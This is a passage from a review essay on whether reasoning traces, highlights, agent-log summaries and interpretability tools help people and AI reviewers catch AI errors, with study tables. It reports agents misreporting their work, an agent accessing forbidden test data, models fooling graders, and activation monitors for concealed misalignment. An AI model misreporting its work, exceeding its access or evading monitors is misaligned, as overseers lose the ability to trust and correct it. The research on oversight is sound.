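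An agent, an AI system that carries out a task using tools such as a web browser, also leaves a log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the log of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. The log contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots. The log of a single task can fill many pages, so designers look for ways to condense it or draw attention to parts of it.

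Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish a reasoning trace from the form in which people see it. They don't treat the trace as a faithful record of the model's computation. Researchers use other tools to try to read that computation from the model's internal activity. A plan or summary directs attention much as a highlight does, by putting some things first. Unlike colour on the original text, it can also omit a mistake or make a bad step sound sensible.

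### Accepting answers after reading the reasoning

Palod and colleagues studied people who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 per condition, and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

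Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw R1's full trace or a summary of it. Another group saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards in support of the answer. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports accuracy and recall, which here is the share of correct answers that people accepted. These two figures can be used to calculate the share of wrong answers they accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 60.9% of correct answers and their accuracy was 53.8%. They therefore rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 53.3%.

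| What came with the answer | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55.2% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

(The paper also gives the acceptance rates directly, and those figures differ from these by up to a point and a half. By that count, people accepted 54% of wrong answers both with the trace and without it.)

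Traces raised people's acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the trace. These results don't fit the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". The claim is fair for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5.

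People who saw the full trace were exactly as accurate as those who saw arguments for and against the answer, although the abstract also says that only the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both groups accepted correct answers about 21 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the answer alone. People who saw the arguments accepted fewer answers of either kind than those who saw the trace. If a model is right more than half the time, people would therefore be more accurate overall with the trace, but would accept fewer wrong answers with the arguments.

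The trace helped, but not with catching errors. People who read it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The two-sided arguments may have worked better, but each rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the drop from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise for correct answers is also near the limit of what a study of this size can detect.

People relied far too much on their impressions of a trace. After each judgement, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. The published figures imply that 45% of answers with a helpful trace were wrong, compared with 56% of those with an unhelpful one, so an unhelpful trace was only a weak sign of error. Some participants may also have called a trace unhelpful because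 they had already rejected the answer.

The trace improved accuracy only when people did not already know the answer. On problems they said they could not solve, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% without it. On problems they said they could answer immediately, it was 63.6% with the trace and 80.0% without it. The researchers had deliberately chosen people who would seldom know the answer, so the second comparison is probably based on few judgements.

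### Plain steps and structured formats

Developers can also have a model present its reasoning in a more organised way. Lim and colleagues compared six formats. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that required combining several facts. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six formats, then planted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the reasoning traces.

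The 50 participants came from courses at the researchers' university. For the error-finding task, each read one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. They marked the step that contained the error or said there was none. At the end of the study, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Noticed an error | Marked the right step | False alarms |
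|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several solutions with a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

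The column for the right step includes only people who marked a specific step in a faulty trace. The other five participants saw no difference in helpfulness between the formats.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain ones better. The preference holds only if the structured formats are counted together. The three structured formats, listed last in the table, got 31 of the 50 votes, but the most popular of them got only two more votes than plain steps.

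People located the error more often in a plain trace (95%) than in a plan followed by a solution (57%). The researchers report no significance tests, but a standard test on these counts gives p = 0.004 if we treat each judgement as independent. Perhaps the plan and the solution mention the same quantity, which makes it harder to say where the mistake began. But structure doesn't always make errors harder to locate, since people located 90% of the errors they marked in the series of smaller questions. The false alarm rates, 8% for plain traces and 19% for plans, differ by only three judgements.

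Participants noticed that there was an error 92–96% of the time, with little difference between formats. A plain trace would therefore be more useful to someone who has to correct the reasoning than to someone who only accepts or rejects the answer. Noticing the error was probably easier than in ordinary work, because participants saw the same problem solved six times and could compare the versions.

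*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a display much closer to highlighting. The model divided its solution to an arithmetic word problem into self-contained steps and labelled the parts of each step, for example as a premise or a partial result. When a reader clicked a part, the software highlighted the parts it depended on. Each of 80 participants checked four solutions, two of them wrong, in either this format or ordinary prose, and tried to correct any mistakes they found.

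People rated the structured version as significantly easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). Those who used it judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people who read plain reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 13 of 37 people recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions with the structured version, compared with 24 of 43 with plain reasoning, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance.

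The structured solutions were about three times as long because each step repeated the context needed to check it. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled the benefit of the clearer layout. Length is unlikely to be the only reason such displays fail. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues tested coloured links that added no words, and students still missed more errors with them.

### Checking what an agent did

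Someone reviewing an agent's work has to check its actions as well as its arguments. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of review using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands at once and could watch, intervene and read the log. One errand was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price when it could not find it. Only three people noticed. In another errand, the log listed three items as added to a shopping basket that held only two, and the participant believed it.

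People found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of condensing it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary had underlined phrases that linked to the evidence. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. In all three, clicking an item opened a screenshot with the relevant part highlighted in yellow.

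| Design | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The comparison is rough because each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer. The participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows the reader the agent's plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one step.

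The third study compared the ordinary log with a new interface that combined the full log with the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it brought up the matching passages and screenshots, with highlights on both. The 12 participants, none of whom had taken part before, judged four finished tasks with each interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

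| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Seconds taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People rejected wrong answers about 15% faster with the new interface, although the margin of error includes zero. The four-percentage-point gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages show that people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole gain. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) with each interface.

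The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt could prompt them to look again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. These averages come from only 11 missed errors per interface, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

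The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers made the ticks and highlights by hand, but based them on the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick. Participants therefore saw the agent's assessment of its own work in a form that resembled an independent check. They tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

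Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new interface for people who rely on the log alone. Some said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### A graph of the agent's work

A different study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that a picture of the agent's steps did help. It introduced Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the log of a finished task into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or writing to a spreadsheet, and the lines show which results went where. Users can click a box to see the operation's inputs and outputs, and can run it again.

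The 20 participants, who all used AI agents at least weekly, reviewed two or three office tasks each. For some tasks they saw only a chat window with the original request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output, and for others they could also open the graph. Their judgments of whether the task had succeeded were correct in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%), a statistically significant difference.

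The benefit varied with the type of error.

| What went wrong | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a fictional place on a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request mixed up where two groups of articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request failed to mention a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read a list of old reviews but did not use it to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

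The graph helped most with the articles and the books, where its shape revealed the fault. The books should have gone to three sheets, but the graph had only two branches. One participant said, "There should be a third branch." Highlights could not have shown the missing branch, just as they could not mark the missing code in the base 7 task. The graph helped little with the fictional place, which looked like any other data passing through the boxes. In the duplicate reviews task, the graph showed that a connection was missing, but most people overlooked it.

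A graph helped here, whereas a flowchart did worst in the study of Magentic-UI. One reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues compared the graph with a chat window that showed very little of the process, while the Magentic-UI participants always had the full log. Another is that the errors differed. A diagram of the steps can show that results went to the wrong place, but it is less likely to show that the agent misread a web page.

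Accuracy also varied with how people checked. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they compared sources, for instance by checking the request against the output or running a step again. They were right in one of the ten sessions where they looked only at the output, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. People chose how to check, so the difference may simply be that more careful people compared sources more often.

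Every task in the study contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score. The results don't show whether the graph would also lead people to reject good work. Wu and colleagues also developed the software on the tasks they used in the study, so its graphs might be less accurate for other tasks.

### Questioning the record through another agent

Some records are too long for anyone to read, even when they are well laid out. DiscoveryAgent, a system that analyzes scientific data over many rounds, saves its code, results and reasoning at every step. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave scientists an audit agent, a separate AI system that can search these files and answer questions about them but cannot change them.

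To test it, the researchers had an AI system write a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They then planted 36 errors that misrepresented the results or methods, avoiding any that were obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. All eight had the paper and the code, and four of them, chosen at random, also had the saved records and the audit agent.

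| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four reviewers without the audit agent found one planted error between them. Of the 21 problems they reported, one matched a planted error, compared with 14 of the 33 reported by the other group. (The remaining reports weren't necessarily mistaken, since an AI-written paper may have contained real faults as well.)

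The difference is large, but the experiment can't show what caused it. The first group couldn't use any AI tools, even an AI-enabled code editor, so giving them a general-purpose chatbot with the paper and code might have reduced the difference. The second group also had records that the first group never saw. A separate test suggests that the records matter. When an AI auditor looked for false claims in DiscoveryAgent's reports on another project, its F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the reports alone.

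Reviewers could challenge the audit agent's findings and ask it to check specific parts of a paper. In one session, it flagged a numerical inconsistency, then withdrew the objection when the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. In another, a reviewer asked it to examine the methods, and it found that the numerical precision stated in the paper did not match the code. An audit agent also found that, during the project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was not supposed to see. It identified the round in which this happened, which let the researchers return to an earlier saved state and continue with tighter restrictions.

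Queen and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the planted errors in an hour.

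## Tests in which an AI system takes the reviewer's place

Human studies of explanations are slow and usually small. Even with 2,166 predictions, Hase and Bansal's study had margins of error of around ten points, and the studies of Magentic-UI's logs had 12 people each. Language models can judge thousands of cases cheaply, so researchers now often give the explanation to an AI reviewer and measure whether the reviewer does better with it.

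AI agents already audit other models, so the AI reviewer in a test is sometimes the tool's actual user. A developer who wants to know whether a tool helps such an agent can test the agent directly. The results are weaker evidence about whether the tool helps people. A language model can process every word of a long record without fatigue, so a highlight that helps people by directing their attention may not help the model. The model also has more knowledge of most subjects than most human reviewers do. If a tool's output doesn't help a capable AI reviewer, it probably won't help people much either, though they might notice something the AI missed. People may also ignore or misread output that does help the AI.

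### Solving the task without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 paper, tested language models as simulators, which predict a classifier's answers on texts such as film reviews and short biographies. Some simulators first received examples of the classifier's answers with explanations. All the simulators then predicted its answers on new texts without receiving explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts.

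Simulators that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The formula for human predictors gives 50% when the classifier is wrong half the time, however well the predictor judges the texts. To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The formula assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is evidently false here. Perhaps both misclassify the same ambiguous texts, or the classifier is sometimes right and the dataset's label is wrong. In either case, a simulator can score well without learning about the classifier, even when the test includes many mistakes.

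LIME highlights on the examples slightly improved the main simulator's predictions. Explanations also helped two other simulators a little, but a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not follow this pattern. The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words that counted against the class, like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators averaged 0.712 with each method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

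People take the same shortcut, as González and colleagues found with the model that followed a silly rule. With AI simulators, researchers can try to block the shortcut by renaming the classes "Class_1" and "Class_2", but this brings back answer leakage. An "explanation" that only gave the real name of each class beat every other concept-based method tested. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

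### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used a much stronger AI reviewer and a harder task. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a language model and runs experiments to explain it. They then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help an AI agent predict the results.

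One investigation began with an error that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, made when explaining a script. The script's randomNum function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE investigates such cases in four steps.

1. The model answers the same prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags an unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of its 30 answers.
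3. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.
4. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, in this case that the names had misled Gemma.

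An investigation costs about $1.90 in Claude fees. The explanations may be wrong or incomplete, so the researchers scored predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

For the test, they turned the edits into claims that a particular change to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false claims from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had chosen to test those edits. A predictor agent read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

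Some predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times. All three read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activation down into features, each with a short label, such as the name of a topic.

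The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
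| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. This also held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the agent could make more queries. The researchers also used Claude Fable 5 to optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success. Three of the four authors had helped develop the natural-language autoencoder, and the fourth had led the work on activation oracles, so they had good reason to give the tools a fair chance.

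Gemini did much worse with two of the tools, while the other predictors were barely affected. If the same output can mislead one AI system but barely affect another, a test with a single AI reviewer is a poor way to predict how people would respond.

Predictors in the test could not alter the prompt, because that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This rule excludes occlusion, a tool that matters for highlights, because its scores are already the results of small experiments on the model. With an activation reading, the agent still has to infer what would happen.

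### Why the tools did not help

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, an AI judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The judge found at least one weaker clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Finding one multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%. But the transcript already gave the predictor most of this evidence, and adding the clues to its prediction raised the score by only 0.001.

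Some outputs improved the predictor's answers, and others misled it. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma chose "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. When the default was changed, Gemma stopped choosing him. Without these descriptions, the predictor had identified where the name came from and leaned towards the right answer.

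The autoencoder mostly made the predictor more sceptical of the claims. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. Highlights also changed how readily many human reviewers accepted answers. These reviewers accepted more answers but got no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

The same kinds of tool have done well on models with planted faults. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that agents with the autoencoder beat other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that readings of individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Karvonen and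 colleagues suggest that such training leaves conspicuous traces. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. Gemma's mistake about randomNum had no such trace, because its cause was an ordinary part of the prompt.

### Whether the result settles practical use

Anyone who can query a model can run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues therefore call the test a proxy for cases in which nobody can check the answer, and they give several reasons why the tools might do better in those cases. The test mostly covered simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic's safety reports on new models cover behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which may be easier to recognise in activations. Investigators can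 also concentrate on unusually specific outputs. They often want to know what a model believed, for example whether it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate, and this may be worth knowing even without a prediction.

The researchers acknowledge that the last reason is weaker than it looks. The belief that a bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass without that belief, which is a causal claim. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, which seems right.

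Another defence of the tools is that they generate hypotheses, which investigators can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. Each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This suggests that finding a hypothesis is seldom the hard part of an investigation, although there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

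The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using CHIVE's explanations as examples. These models' explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An explanation's value therefore depends on what its reader could have worked out alone, which is another reason to be cautious about applying results from AI predictors to people.

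### When researchers know the rule

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, tested feature attributions, which were not among CHIVE's three tools. It tested them on 720 small language models that the team had trained to follow known rules. Each model read ten facts about a case and answered yes or no. For instance, one rule made the model answer "yes" when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

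The researchers also trained some models to explain their answers by stating their real rule and others by citing facts unrelated to it, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with one extra source of information, and then predicted the model's answers to 90 more cases. The table shows the auditor's accuracy.

| Extra information for the auditor | No training in explanation | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
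|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients and relevance patching, the two attribution methods in the table, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when the model's explanations were absent or misleading. When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as these methods. The sparse autoencoder gave no reliable benefit, and neither did circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the model influence one another.

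Zhong and colleagues think the other methods failed because they mostly revealed what each fact was, not whether the model used it. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 55% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2% with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words.

Attributions were better at showing which facts mattered than how they mattered. On rules with four facts, relevance patching raised the auditor's F1 score for naming the right facts from 34% to 57%, but raised the accuracy of its predictions only from 57% to 61%. To make predictions, the auditor also had to work out thresholds, such as a risk above 70, and a high attribution score for "risk" doesn't show what the threshold is. Heatmaps had a similar limitation in Colin and colleagues' experiments.

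Part of the gain may be possible without access to the model's internals. A simple program searched for decision rules that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among those rules. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as the auditor with gradients. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took, but its success suggests that the auditor could have learned more from the answers. The setting also suits attributions unusually well, since every case has the same ten labelled facts. LIME's only significant gain in Hase and Bansal's experiment was on tabular data, which has the same structure.

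### Readings of internal activity as monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its earlier focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now gives priority to research that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It works on monitors that read a model's activations for signs of misalignment that the model doesn't put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

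One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and wants to know what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act.

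CHIVE's results matter more for investigating why a model acted as it did than for monitoring. A monitor that can't identify the cause can still be useful if it flags signs of concealment often enough for someone to take a closer look. An investigator should, where possible, change the suspected cause and run the model again. That is difficult when the suspected cause is the model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, because an edit that removes the belief may change much else about the situation.

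## Whether the findings carry over to oversight of AI systems

In most of the human studies, highlights and similar explanations changed how fast people worked or how often they agreed with the model, but seldom made them better at catching its errors. It is tempting to infer that highlights won't help people who oversee AI systems either. That inference needs four premises:

1. The experiments show that highlights have no worthwhile benefit, and did not merely fail to detect one.
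2. Overseeing an AI system is the same kind of task as the ones in the experiments.
3. Overseers resemble the people who took part.
4. Overseers meet errors about as often as the participants did.

None of these is entirely true, and some of the differences count against highlights instead of for them.

### Whether null results show an absence of benefit

When a difference is not statistically significant, highlights may have made no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one. A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose two groups of 80 people judge the same texts, one group with highlights, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If highlights raise accuracy by five points, the study has about an 89% chance of finding a significant difference. If they raise it by two points, the chance is only about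 24%. Researchers can calculate power before running a study, but according to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), 111 of 126 quantitative user studies of explainable AI reported no power analysis.

A statistical test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure for this. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say three points of accuracy, then uses one test to check whether the data rule out a gain of at least that size and another to check whether they rule out a loss of at least that size. If the data rule out both, the researcher can treat the two conditions as equivalent for practical purposes. With 80 people per group and no observed difference, the margin of error for these tests is about 2.6 points, so both succeed.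 With 20 people per group, it is about 5.2 points, and the result is inconclusive.

The threshold has to come from outside the statistics. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100 mm line. Researchers treat 9 mm as the smallest important difference because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. Among the studies of highlights, Baer and colleagues also set a threshold. Alongside each ordinary test, they tested whether they could rule out a drop in accuracy of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 charts. A 10-point margin would be far too large for checking drug doses.

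Pooling studies gives more statistical power than a single study has. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27, with 7,706 participants in the main comparison. Both compared people who saw the AI's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer. The table gives the results as standardised differences, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is one percentage point of accuracy.

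| Effect of adding an explanation to the AI's answer | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, all explanations | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, all explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Haag, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

People given the AI's answer with an explanation outperformed people given no help by 0.59 in the earlier analysis and 0.52 in the later one, so nearly all of the benefit came from the answer. The average gain from feature attributions is probably real but very small. It may be even smaller than the table shows, because studies with a high risk of bias reported larger gains (0.28). If three points of accuracy is the threshold for a worthwhile benefit, the pooled evidence shows that explanations did not reach it on average.

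Explanations may work better in some settings than the average suggests. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, which in the example above ranges from a loss of roughly six points of accuracy to a gain of seven. Haag found less variation, most of which came from five of the 68 comparisons, and removing those five hardly changed the average. Both analyses cover only classification tasks and measure only accuracy, which can stay the same when people miss more errors but also reject fewer correct answers.

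A broader analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23), and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. The overall pattern was similar (0.53 and −0.35), but this time the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

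That is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it is weak evidence for highlights. It comes from comparing different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Explanations from generative AI are also more likely to be written text than highlighted words.

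*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps on images, 47 of which had a comparison without heatmaps. Benefits appeared in 55% of the 47, null results in 70% and harm in 30%. These percentages overlap because many studies reported more than one kind of result. They also don't measure the size of each effect, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. The review is more useful for showing where heatmaps helped, which depended most on the task.

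Another objection is that participants often didn't know what counted as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if an ideal reasoner could have worked out the best choice from what participants were told. Participants therefore need some idea of how often each outcome occurs and how the researchers will score each choice. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's judgement, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

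If a study doesn't say whether a missed error is worse than a false alarm, one participant may reject everything doubtful while another accepts it, and both are following the instructions. This makes it hard to blame participants for their errors. The vague instructions are less of a problem when comparing people with and without highlights, since both groups received them, but the extra variation could hide a real benefit.

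Cruder measures could also hide an effect of explanations, because someone who accepts a wrong answer may have been misled by the AI or may have made the same mistake alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) separated these cases by asking 274 people for a decision before and after they saw the AI's advice. This let them count how often people kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Feature-based explanations, examples and the two combined did not improve on the advice alone.

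The first premise therefore mostly holds for accuracy on short classification tasks. Where it fails, highlights appear slightly more helpful than the individual null results suggest, but the pooled estimates make a large average benefit unlikely.

### A short text and a long record

Someone judging a hotel review reads a paragraph and decides whether it is genuine or fake, and the researcher knows the right answer. An overseer checking an AI agent that spent a night repairing a company's software would have to use a log of hundreds of actions to decide whether the agent weakened a security check on purpose, hid a failed test or pursued some aim of its own. There may be no single sentence in the log that settles this, because an action such as deleting a test can be sabotage or ordinary maintenance depending on the context.

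People can read a short review in full, but few will read every line of a long log, so highlights that lead them to the right place could save a lot of searching. Highlighted paths helped in this way on the largest mazes tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Müller points to older research on visual inspection, in which correct marks consistently helped people find targets. She suggests that many tests of heatmaps found no such benefit because participants already knew where to look and had trouble with the judgement that followed.

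Whether the findings carry over depends largely on what the marks mean. A feature attribution could show which earlier words led the agent to delete a test. A separate monitoring system could mark the deletion itself as suspicious. The second kind of mark resembles a box around a possible tumour, and the experiments on word importance provide little evidence about it. The closest evidence from text comes from translation, where marks on possible errors helped people find reversed meanings and other serious mistakes.

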